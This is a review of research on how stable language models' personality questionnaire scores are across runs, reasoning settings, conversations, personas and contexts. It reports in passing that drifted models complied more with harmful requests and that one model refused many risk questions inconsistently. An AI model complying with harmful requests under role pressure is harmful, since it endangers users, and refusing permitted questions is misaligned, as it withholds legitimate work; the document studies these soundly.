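Tosato and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models' ratings are steadier partly because the scale limits how far they can vary. Larger models rated themselves higher on the desirable traits and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits, often beyond the usual human range. A model that typically answers 5, the highest option, can only vary downwards.

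### From a question to a trait

A trait score averages several questions, about nine for each trait in these questionnaires, so errors on single questions partly cancel out. If the errors on *k* questions each have a standard deviation of *s* and any two of them correlate at *c*, then:

error of the trait score = *s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) ÷ *k*)

With *s* = 0.3, *k* = 9 and independent errors (*c* = 0), the error is 0.3 ÷ √9, or 0.10. The table shows the effect of correlated errors. Two runs of an unchanged model would differ by no more than the value in the third column 95% of the time. The fourth column gives the reliability of one run for comparing models, assuming that models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.4.

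| Correlation between errors | Error of the trait score | Gap between two runs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The errors in a single conversation are unlikely to be independent. If "Is talkative" comes early and the model answers 5, it may be more likely to agree with "Is outgoing, sociable" later, and both errors shift the extraversion score in the same direction. Reverse-scored questions reduce this effect. If an order makes the model agree with everything, its answers to both "Is talkative" and "Is reserved" rise, and the two increases cancel out in the extraversion score. Tosato and colleagues plot the spread of trait scores across orders, but the 0.3 figure they emphasise is for single questions.

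Averaging a trait score over several random orders also reduces its error. With 25 orders, an error of 0.22 drops to about 0.04. Using one fixed order for every run removes the variation from the results, but the score still includes that order's effect. The same order could also affect two versions of a model differently, so keeping it fixed does not guarantee a fair comparison.

### History, wording and personas

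Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history by comparing runs in which a model could see its earlier answers with runs in which it saw each question alone. They needed variation that would remain when the model saw each question alone, so they had Qwen3 235B write 100 paraphrases of every question, and two of the researchers checked and improved them.

Seeing the history made the four large models more consistent and the 19 small ones much less consistent. Large models may keep their answers in line with earlier ones, while the extra text may disrupt small models, though the experiment does not test that explanation. *LLMs and Personalities*, an earlier workshop paper by Tosato, Hegazy and colleagues in the same group, reported that history increased variation overall. The later result suggests that the overall effect depends on how many small models a study includes.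 These experiments measure variation between runs, not steady drift within a conversation.

The evidence about large models is weaker than the *p*-value below 0.001 suggests. That value comes from a signed-rank test, which compares pairs of measurements. With four models as the units, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 0.125, so the test must have counted individual questions. It shows that history made these four models more stable across many questions, but four is a small sample of large models.

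Paraphrasing changed the same four models' answers more than reordering did. Some of that change may be reasonable, because two sentences with nearly the same meaning can differ in strength. A respondent could rate "worries a lot" 3 and "tends to worry" 4 without being inconsistent. The researchers' checks reduce this problem but can't remove it from 100 versions of every question.

The abstract reports that "misaligned personas" made answers significantly more variable than the plain assistant did. The appendix shows a significant increase for the schizophrenia persona, but not for the antisocial one (*p* = 0.26), which is the closer match to a misaligned system. The schizophrenia prompt followed psychiatric diagnostic criteria, which include disorganised thinking, so the erratic answers could be the result of the model following its instructions. A few sentences of instruction can also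 make answers less variable, as the teacher and monk personas did.

The adapted questionnaires gave about the same spread as the originals (*p* = 0.29), so odd, human-centred statements do not seem to be the main cause of the variation. The two versions overlap by about a fifth, which makes some similarity inevitable but is too little to explain the result.

### Why reasoning adds variation

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Tosato and colleagues compared the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude families with reasoning on and off, and the GPT-OSS models at several levels of reasoning effort. They ran all the models at a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work poorly at 0. The answers varied more when the models reasoned more.

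They also measured perplexity, which for one answer is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain to give that answer. Perplexity generally fell when the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models used reasoning. The researchers call the combination of lower perplexity and higher spread paradoxical.

A simple example shows how reasoning can lower perplexity without making answers more consistent. Suppose that without reasoning, a model gives "4" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%. Its average perplexity is about 2, and its answers have a standard deviation of 0.49. Now suppose that with reasoning, it argues for 4 in 60% of runs and for 5 in the other 40%, and always gives the answer it argued for. The standard deviation is still 0.49, but the perplexity is 1 because the reasoning has already determined the digit. This perplexity is measured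 only at the digit, so it doesn't include the uncertainty in the reasoning.

Reasoning also adds randomness. A model that answers directly makes one random draw, for the digit, while a model that reasons first makes one for every piece of text, and a different early sentence can lead to a different conclusion. Tosato and colleagues explain the result in a similar way, saying that the model gives different justifications in different runs. But the finding applies to random sampling, so it should not be combined with the order effects measured at temperature 0 as if both had the same source.

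### The claim about architecture

The claim that models lack the "architectural foundations" for consistency can mean two things. The weaker reading is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees consistency. This seems right, because a model normally keeps no record of how it described itself in an earlier run, so any consistency has to come from training.

The results count against the stronger reading, that the design of language models prevents consistency. Nearly all current models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, yet they differ greatly in how consistently they answer. In the PERSIST data, larger models' answers varied less, and instructions to act as a monk reduced the variation without any change to the model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier test of an anxiety questionnaire with reworded questions and shuffled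 answer options, in which six of 12 models had acceptable reliability.

Further training can also reduce the variation without changing the architecture. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) found that the standard deviation of models' Big Five scores fell by about 15% to 33% after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower task. The fine-tuning was meant to give the models particular personalities, so they may have learned little beyond how to answer this kind of question.

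The study also lacks the human comparison that its conclusion needs. Tosato and colleagues contrast language models with people, who keep "relatively stable self-representations". Their charts include human averages and standard deviations, but those describe how much people differ from one another. They did not measure how much one person's answers vary over many shuffled versions of the same questionnaire, which would be the comparable figure for people. People's answers also depend on question order, and the two forms the Gombe assistant filled out three days apart correlated at only 0.66.

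### Telling one model from another

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models have stable and recognisable profiles. They gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 questions in total, covering 20 traits from agreeableness to sadistic impulses. Each model completed all seven five times in English and five times in Chinese, and its profile shifted somewhat with the language.

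Correlations between repeated runs were high for most models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most repeatable, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 was less so. Two runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of different models.

The researchers then trained a program on four of the five runs and tested whether it could identify which of the nine models had produced each set of answers in the fifth. It was right about 81% to 83% of the time from the answers alone, and about 84% when it also used the pattern of unanswered questions. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Some errors were almost inevitable because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles. A program that always identified the other seven models but guessed between these two would be right 89% of the time.

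Features of the procedure also help to explain the high agreement between runs:

- Shao and colleagues sent every question as a separate request with no history, so question order could not affect the answers. The variation that dominates the main PERSIST result was absent, and what remained came mostly from sampling at each model's default temperature.
- They calculated reliability across the questions within each model. A model that always agrees with kind statements and disagrees with cruel ones will have a high correlation between runs, even if its answers to similar statements vary. The Gombe assistant's 0.66 across 24 adjectives has the same weakness.
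- They resubmitted a question up to four times if a model refused it or gave no usable answer, and their intraclass correlations left out any question that still lacked an answer in one of the five runs. This removes some of the questions on which a model is least settled.

Overall, 13.3% of answers were missing, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 37.8%. Missing answers can change a trait score even when the remaining answers stay the same. If a model answers three extraversion questions with 5, 5 and 3, its score is 4.33. If it repeats the first two answers in the next run but refuses the third question, its score is 5. Extraversion had some of the highest rates of missing answers and some of the lowest reliability, so missing answers may partly explain the low reliability.

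### Why both results can hold

Reliability depends on how much one model's scores vary between runs relative to how much models differ from each other. Suppose a trait score has a run-to-run error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference between two runs of one model then has a standard deviation of 0.14, while the difference between runs of two randomly chosen models has a standard deviation of 0.58. A program comparing 20 such traits at once would rarely confuse two of these models.

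Someone choosing between models needs the differences between them to be larger than the noise, while someone who relies on a single model needs its own variation to be small. High reliability in a group of very different models doesn't establish that each model's variation is small. Conversely, the two Claude models are so alike that even very consistent answers could not reliably show which model gave them, just as careful keepers can have a low ICC when they rate animals that hardly differ.

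Other studies find that differences between models persist even when each model's answers vary. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which uses a questionnaire designed for language models, reports correlations of at least 0.965 across runs for every trait. It cautions that these correlations measure how consistently the same 25 models generate answers, which differs from retesting people, whose memory and mood change. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, reversed the order of the answer options. With fixed options, models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93, and the average moved by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. With open-ended answers, the correlation was 0.73 and the average moved by 0.03 in the opposite direction, so some models changed places.

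Two models can repeatedly score differently on a questionnaire for reasons other than the trait it names. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found that one underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between 50 models on 45 questionnaires. Models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to give socially desirable answers. Two models could therefore differ reliably in their scores for empathy, mindfulness and emotional control mainly because one is more likely to describe itself as having experiences.

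Consistent answers may also come from familiarity with the questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers to standard questionnaires with the probabilities they gave to different replies in everyday scenarios. The questionnaire answers grouped clearly by trait, but the probabilities did not. This difference suggests that models may recognise the wording of a well-known test and answer accordingly. If so, a high retest correlation would show that they recognise the test every time.

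### Choices instead of self-descriptions

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's self-description by giving it a decision and seeing what it chooses. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed payment of 5 to 15 imaginary tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Each model made this choice 50 times for each of the 11 payments. The researchers estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the payment at which it would choose the gamble half the time. Since the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, a certainty equivalent well below 10 means the model avoids risk.

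The study measured two kinds of stability. Sampling stability is how much the certainty equivalent varies when the prompt stays the same, which corresponds to test-retest reliability. The researchers estimated it by simulating the experiment 2,000 times from the observed choices and scaling the result to a single play. Perturbation stability is how far the certainty equivalent moves when details that should not matter are changed. The researchers swapped the order of the options, presented the 11 payments together or separately, and changed the answer format. They also rewrote the prompt in dozens of ways, including as a legal notice and a game show, and added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday."

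Despite their names, both measures are spreads, so lower numbers mean steadier choices. The table gives them in tokens for four current models.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
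| One sentence added | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The article describes Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the other three models, but by the article's own definition it was less stable. Its answers changed by almost 1.5 tokens, about 15% of the gamble's average value, depending on whether it saw the payments together. The other models' answers hardly changed.

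Small changes in preference could still produce zeros because the payments rose in steps of one token. A model that always gambles when offered 9 tokens and always accepts 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, and a change in its preference would register only if it altered one of those choices. For the rewritten prompts and added sentences, the researchers also reported the range over the steadiest 80% of results, which leaves out the versions that might have changed a model's preference most.

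Some of the added sentences, such as "These Tokens matter a great deal" and a claim that the tokens convert to computing credits, are arguably relevant, because a cautious chooser could reasonably respond to higher stakes. That could account for part of the 0.907 for Opus 5, but not for the effect of the order of the options.

### Steadier choices in newer models

Mikaelson and colleagues also ran a smaller set of changes on 15 OpenAI models, from the GPT-4 generation to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. Both spreads generally shrank from one generation to the next, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones of the same generation. However, sampling spread rose from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6 mini, and the small GPT-5.4 models gave an irregular perturbation result that the researchers can't explain.

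Over the same generations, the models' choices moved towards the gamble's average value of 10 tokens. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers suggest that newer models answer more steadily because they calculate this average and compare it with the payment, which gives the same result however the question is worded.

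Results from the early models support this account, since those models came closer to the average value when they could reason first or see all the payments together, both of which make the calculation easier. Results from more realistic scenarios also support it. When a bad outcome triggered a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range between the worst and best outcomes. The shift was 0.15 to 0.24 when the scenario left open whether to maximise a number or hold back. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are steady when one rule clearly applies, whether or not that rule is to maximise the average.

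This could also explain why reasoning added variation in the PERSIST experiments but leaves many choices between gambles almost fixed. Two chains of reasoning about a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens should both arrive at an expected value of 10. There is no such calculation for a questionnaire item like "Is talkative", and two chains of reasoning can reach different answers with equally good arguments. The near-zero spreads for gambles are therefore weak evidence that the same models would answer a personality questionnaire as steadily. They also don't show that a model has a general attitude to risk, because GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious as the sums rose from \$10 to \$10 million.

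Newer models do not always answer more consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, whereas Opus 5 refused none. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the certain option first.

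## Trait scores over the course of a conversation

Conversations with a language model often run to dozens of messages, and every earlier message is part of the input for the next answer. A model's trait scores could therefore change during a conversation even though its parameters stay the same. Researchers call a steady change of this kind persona drift, where the persona is the character the model presents. The PERSIST experiments measured how much scores varied between runs, not whether they moved steadily in one direction.

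### Pairs of models discussing personal themes

Choi, Hong and colleagues ran an early test in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024). They had two copies of the same model discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death, taken from a 1997 experiment on how strangers become close. Nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, each held 20 of these conversations without an assigned character. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the models answered 14 questionnaires with the conversation so far included in the input. The questionnaires had 40 subscales covering personality, relationships, motivation and emotion.

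Larger models' scores changed more. Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant change on 23 of the 40 subscales, compared with 6 for the 70B version and 7 for the 405B version. The larger Mixtral and Qwen models also changed on more subscales than the smaller ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that large models invented details about their own lives, which then influenced later answers. Small models more often replied that they were an AI and explained the theme in general terms.

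This method counts any change that isn't statistically significant as stability. Changes are less likely to be significant when a model's answers vary a lot from one conversation to the next, and small models' answers varied more in the PERSIST experiments. Some of the small models' apparent stability could therefore be due to noise hiding real changes.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B personas. GPT-4o kept 5 subscales steady without a persona, 2 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and 6 with emotionally sensitive ones. Llama kept 7 steady without a persona, 16 with the outgoing personas and 10 with the sensitive ones. Another 2024 study, summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), found that LLaMA-2-70B had drifted significantly after eight rounds of talking to itself. Later work found that models with an assigned persona keep describing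 themselves in the same way but show less of the persona in what they write.

### Self-reports and observers' ratings

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, measured both, using as their trait the intensity of ADHD symptoms such as inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness. ADHD is a diagnosis, not a personality trait in the usual sense, but it has a standard questionnaire with one form for self-ratings and another for observers. The researchers used the questionnaire's 12-item ADHD Index, which is scored from 0 to 36.

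The study covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, GPT OSS 120B, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each played an adult with high, moderate or low ADHD symptoms, using three versions of the persona description, and also took part with no description (the default persona). Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted as observers without seeing the persona instructions.

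The first experiment measured stability between conversations. In each of 3,473 separate runs, a model wrote an account of a typical workday and then filled in the questionnaire. There were about 50 runs for each combination of model, persona and description. The second experiment followed 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, about 20 per combination, in which another language model acted as a neutral partner and asked only simple follow-up questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in the questionnaire and the judges rated the conversation so far.

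| Persona | Self-report, workday account | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, workday account | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 | 28.2 | 28.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Default | 14.7 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Between conversations, the persona accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reports and 90% in observers' ratings. Variation between runs under the same conditions accounted for about 7% of each. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret this as strong stability. But the percentages, like the reliabilities that Shao and colleagues reported, depend on how much the subjects differed, and the averages in this study ranged from 1 to 29. Without a persona, DeepSeek's self-reports ranged from 0 to 17.

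Within conversations, the average self-report stayed level, while observers' scores for the high persona fell by a fifth. Turn number accounted for only 1.3% of the variance in observers' ratings, partly because scores for the low and default personas had little room to fall. That figure therefore understates the fall for the high persona.

Scores for the high persona fell least for Gemini (1.3 points) and Claude (1.6) and most for GPT 5.1 (5.5). The article describes Claude as the steadiest, but its table shows a slightly smaller fall for Gemini. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same between turns 6 and 18, with a rank correlation of 0.75, although five of the seven had final scores within a point of each other.

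There are reasons to trust the judges, at least on single texts. Five psychologists rated 20 of the workday accounts, and their average agreed with the judges' average at an ICC of 0.95, though the accounts ranged from low to high personas, which raises an ICC. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) compared the two kinds of measure and found that both exaggerated the simulated patients' symptoms in the same pattern, which suggests that the exaggeration came from the persona rather than the judges.

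The reliability of a single judge fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, partly because the personas' scores had moved closer together. It is also unclear how the judges weighed earlier turns against later ones. If they averaged over all the turns so far, the high persona's scores of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 would mean that successive blocks of six turns scored 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4, a much steeper fall. If they instead kept a running total of symptoms, scores would tend to rise with length, so the real fall would again be larger than the measured one.

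### Claude and GPT 5.1 without a persona

The results for the default persona come closest to measuring the model's own character. The table gives averages, with standard deviations between conversations in brackets.

| Model | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.4 (1.35) | 19.4 (2.50) | 2.07 (1.21) | 4.48 (2.88) |
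| GPT 5.1 | 16.0 (0.89) | 16.2 (1.64) | 2.68 (1.75) | 1.65 (1.62) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4 (4.22) | 15.6 (4.12) | 1.39 (0.56) | 2.63 (2.40) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.3 (1.63) | 13.8 (3.12) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.73 (0.82) |
| GPT OSS 120B | 15.7 (4.63) | 17.2 (1.15) | 0.87 (0.46) | 1.22 (0.51) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 (3.09) | 8.7 (4.57) | 0.53 (0.55) | 0.43 (0.62) |
| Grok 4.1 | 16.6 (2.20) | 16.5 (4.09) | 1.60 (1.04) | 1.19 (0.83) |

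Claude's self-report rose by 1.0 point and its observer score by 2.41. With 20 conversations, the standard error of a difference between two averages is roughly:

standard error = √((SD at turn 6² + SD at turn 18²) ÷ 20)

This gives 0.63 for the self-report and 0.70 for the observer score. The self-report rises by 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, and the observer score by 3.5 standard errors. The formula treats the two turns as separate samples, although they come from the same conversations, and the article does not report the correlation between the scores at the two turns. This hardly matters for Claude's observer score, because even the least favourable correlation would leave the rise at 2.6 standard errors.

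The average observer score for Claude probably rose. The standard deviation more than doubled, so scores changed a lot in some conversations and very little in others. A score of 4.48 is still far below the 13.8 that Claude received at turn 18 when it played the moderate persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1 were both among the judges, so each helped rate its own text.

GPT 5.1's self-report did not change. Its observer score fell by 1.03, which is smaller than the standard deviation at either turn and equal to 1.9 standard errors. The fall is just short of significance if the scores at the two turns are independent, but would be significant if a conversation's scores at the two turns correlated at about 0.15 or more. A small fall is plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

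Self-reports also changed in individual models, though their average stayed level. Llama's fell by 2.5 points (3.2 standard errors) and Gemini's rose by 3.2 (2.4 standard errors), largely cancelling out. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues write that self-reports changed by between −0.7 and +1.6 points in every model, but this range excludes the default persona. With 14 changes in the table, one or two of this size could be chance, though the evidence is strongest for the changes in Claude's observer score and Llama's self-report. Grok's figures are weak because only 14 of its 20 conversations produced usable data, and only eight of those had a self-report at turn 6.

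### Fewer occasions to show a trait

A model with the high persona can score 28 on the questionnaire at turn 18 because the persona description is still part of its input and the questionnaire covers the same symptoms. The observers can only score what appears in the conversation. If the conversation moves from missed deadlines to weekend plans, the text may show few signs of ADHD, even if the model would report many symptoms when asked.

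The same group tested this explanation with five models in a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Simulated students talked about their school day for nine turns. Some talked freely with a neutral partner. Others answered fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, so that every part of the conversation covered a situation in which symptoms could show. The judges rated only the latest three turns. The researchers also kept the questionnaire out of the conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

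The observers' score for the high persona fell by 4.0 points out of 36 in free conversation and by 0.1 with the fixed questions. The persona's self-reports barely changed in either case. The persona may have had fewer occasions to show in free conversation, but repeated questions about homework may also draw out symptoms that the model would otherwise have stopped mentioning. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues raise this second possibility and say that the mechanism can't be determined from the result.

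Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested reminders on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them from the simulated student, and judges rated each block of four turns on an 18-item scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. When the researchers repeated the full persona description three times during the conversation, the average score ended at 13.2. The final average was highest, at 18.9, when a separate model wrote instructions about the symptoms that had faded.

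Each reminder stayed in the input for only one reply. The score rose by 0.8 points on average in blocks that followed a repeat of the full description and fell by 5.2 in the others. This difference is somewhat exaggerated because the blocks without reminders include the steep fall at the start. Still, the models could clearly produce the behaviour late in a conversation. This is weak evidence that an unchanged persona had persisted, since a new instruction to act distractedly would probably work on any model at any point.

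Other personas fade towards the model's default behaviour. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic personas became less hostile and cold personas became warmer over conversations of 100 turns. Comparison with each model's behaviour without a persona showed that this drift towards the default was not random variation. ADHD scores follow the same pattern when they fall towards the default level, which is close to zero in observer ratings.

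Models can keep to a persona throughout a story. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, scored how well six models kept to their characters' knowledge, relationships and traits. With an explicit persona, average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and they typically showed no upward or downward trend over a whole story. Without one, the models matched their characters less well as the story grew longer. A story may regularly prompt a model to act in character, as the fixed questions did for the simulated students, but the study did not test that effect separately.

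### Subjects that move a model from its usual character

The subject of a conversation can also move a model away from its default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) while the models answered as ordinary assistants and while they played hundreds of characters, such as a ghost or a consultant. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how closely its current state resembles its usual one.

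The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their usual character during coding and writing tasks, but moved steadily away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near its usual character, while emotional confessions, demands that it describe its own experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away. These effects appeared in all three models, whichever model played the user.

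Movement along the axis can affect behaviour. Lu and colleagues used role instructions to place Qwen 3 32B at different points on the axis and then made a harmful request. The model complied more often the further it was from its usual position (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from that position but the demon gave more harmful answers.

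The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position. These results don't fully separate the effect of the message from that of the conversation, because a user who is 12 turns into a painful subject writes different messages from one who is just starting.

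A model may drift even during coding if the session is long enough. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift after long coding sessions in some of the 23 models it tested, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. The sessions came from existing transcripts, so the study does not show how far each model would drift in a session of its own.

### Mood, company or trait

A drift in a language model's trait scores during a conversation is temporary, like an animal's mood. But a mood is also a state of the animal's body, and an irritable chimpanzee may stay irritable after its companions leave. A language model with fixed parameters keeps only the text from one reply to the next. Unlike a mood, the drift can therefore be removed completely by deleting the conversation and brought back by pasting the same conversation into a new session.

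The evidence better fits the view that scores change in response to the conversation partner. They depended on what the partner asked about, how recently a reminder had appeared and what the latest message said. Primates also respond to those around them, and Manson and Perry suggested that a capuchin's neuroticism depends partly on its current social position. But a model also responds to its own earlier replies, as with the invented life stories in the 2024 conversations, so its scores can shift somewhat even with a neutral partner.

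The Texas keepers were told to ignore recent incidents and judge typical behaviour. By that standard, a change that disappears in the next conversation is variation around a trait rather than a change in the trait itself. However, how far a model's scores typically move could itself be a trait. With the same high persona and the same kind of partner, GPT 5.1 lost 5.5 points and Gemini lost 1.3. If that gap held up with other personas and partners, it would be a lasting difference between the two versions.

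### What a fresh conversation adds

A fresh conversation shows how a model version behaves before earlier messages can influence it. Scores from 20 fresh conversations are also independent, unlike scores from 20 turns of one conversation, which all depend on how it began. If two versions' scores in fresh conversations differ by more than the scores vary between runs, earlier messages can't explain the difference, as they could late in a long conversation.

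*Stable Personas* took its first reading within a conversation at turn 6, so the conversations alone don't show where the models started. The workday accounts from the first experiment are a rough substitute, although writing the account may have influenced the answers that followed. For the default persona they change how some of the movements look:

| Score | After the workday account | Turn 6 | Turn 18 |
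|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, observers | 2.61 | 2.07 | 4.48 |
| GPT 5.1, observers | 2.24 | 2.68 | 1.65 |
| Gemini, self-report | 15.0 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama, self-report | 16.5 | 16.3 | 13.8 |

Gemini's apparent rise of 3.2 points between turns 6 and 18 was mostly a return to its starting level, and GPT 5.1's fall shrinks to 0.6 points. Claude's rise and Llama's fall remain.

*SPASM* (2026), a method for generating long dialogues, takes a baseline measurement by asking the model about its persona's concerns, emotions and motives before the conversation begins. It then repeats the questions during the conversation and measures how far the answers differ from the original ones.

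Coding tools often replace old messages with a summary when a session gets too long, but *ContextEcho* found that this did not reliably undo the drift. A new chat may not be a fresh start either if the product adds notes from earlier chats to the input. How a model will behave 50 messages into a conversation about someone's grief has to be measured in conversations of that length, because it is hard to predict from fresh runs.

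## Trait scores under different prompts, settings and languages

An animal can behave differently from one place to another without its personality having changed. Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, distinguish stability over time from consistency across situations. They report that the few primate studies on these questions found high stability over time, in both people's judgements and observed behaviour, as long as researchers combined enough observations. Consistency across situations was only low to moderate. Both results resemble those for people.

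The subjects were 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. The researchers measured most traits in several situations, for instance testing curiosity with both an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar food, and repeated all the measurements within 50 days. An ape that reached for every new object but threw new food out of its cage would be inconsistent in its curiosity across the two tests. If it did exactly the same seven weeks later, its curiosity would still be perfectly stable over time.

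A language model's situation consists of text, such as the system prompt, the language of the question, or a description of where the model is supposed to be. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) counts a profile as reflecting a trait only if it recurs across different questions, framings and tasks. This standard seems right for changes that should make no difference, such as the order of the answer options, but too strict for changes that would affect anyone, since most people are less talkative at a funeral than at a party.

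*How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* reports that models' choices between pairs of outcomes looked stable when researchers reworded the question, reordered the options or changed the temperature, but shifted when the same question came up within a realistic use of the model. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

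### Places and life events

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, measured how much an imagined place or life event changes a model's trait scores. They tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini, and two agent frameworks that ran on GPT-4o-mini, AutoGen and CAMEL. An agent framework is software that gives a model extra instructions and lets it work through tasks in several steps.

The questionnaire was the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which has 12 questions per trait, each answered from 1 to 5, so trait scores range from 12 to 60. The Geneva medical students' questionnaire had an equally wide range, and their agreeableness scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a shift of 10 points is large by human standards.

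Yu and colleagues first told each system to be itself and averaged its scores over five trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoGen scored about 46 to 50 on openness and conscientiousness and 28 to 33 on neuroticism. Scores varied little between trials, and the researchers conclude that the systems have a stable baseline. The reliability of a single trial ranged from 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.96 for Gemini. However, the researchers accepted a set of trials only if its averaged reliability exceeded 0.8 and reran the others, so low reliabilities were unlikely to appear in the results.

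They then placed the systems in six locations, such as a bar, a workplace and a vehicle, and in six life events, including marriage, divorce and unemployment. The table lists the main shifts they describe, in points.

| System | Places | Life events |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Openness and extraversion up to +10 | Extraversion up to +9.3, agreeableness about +5 (new relationship, marriage) |
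| Claude Sonnet 4 | More than +7 in a bar | Conscientiousness and agreeableness more than −12, neuroticism more than +14 (divorce, unemployment) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conscientiousness about −2, neuroticism up to +5 | Extraversion −10.3, agreeableness −5.6, neuroticism +11.6 (divorce) |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Conscientiousness about −2, neuroticism up to +5 | Neuroticism up to +17.9 |
| CAMEL | Conscientiousness and extraversion −4 to −6 | Further falls in the same traits, higher neuroticism |
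| AutoGen | Conscientiousness nearly −20 in several places | Conscientiousness −16 to −18, extraversion nearly −10 (unemployment, graduation) |

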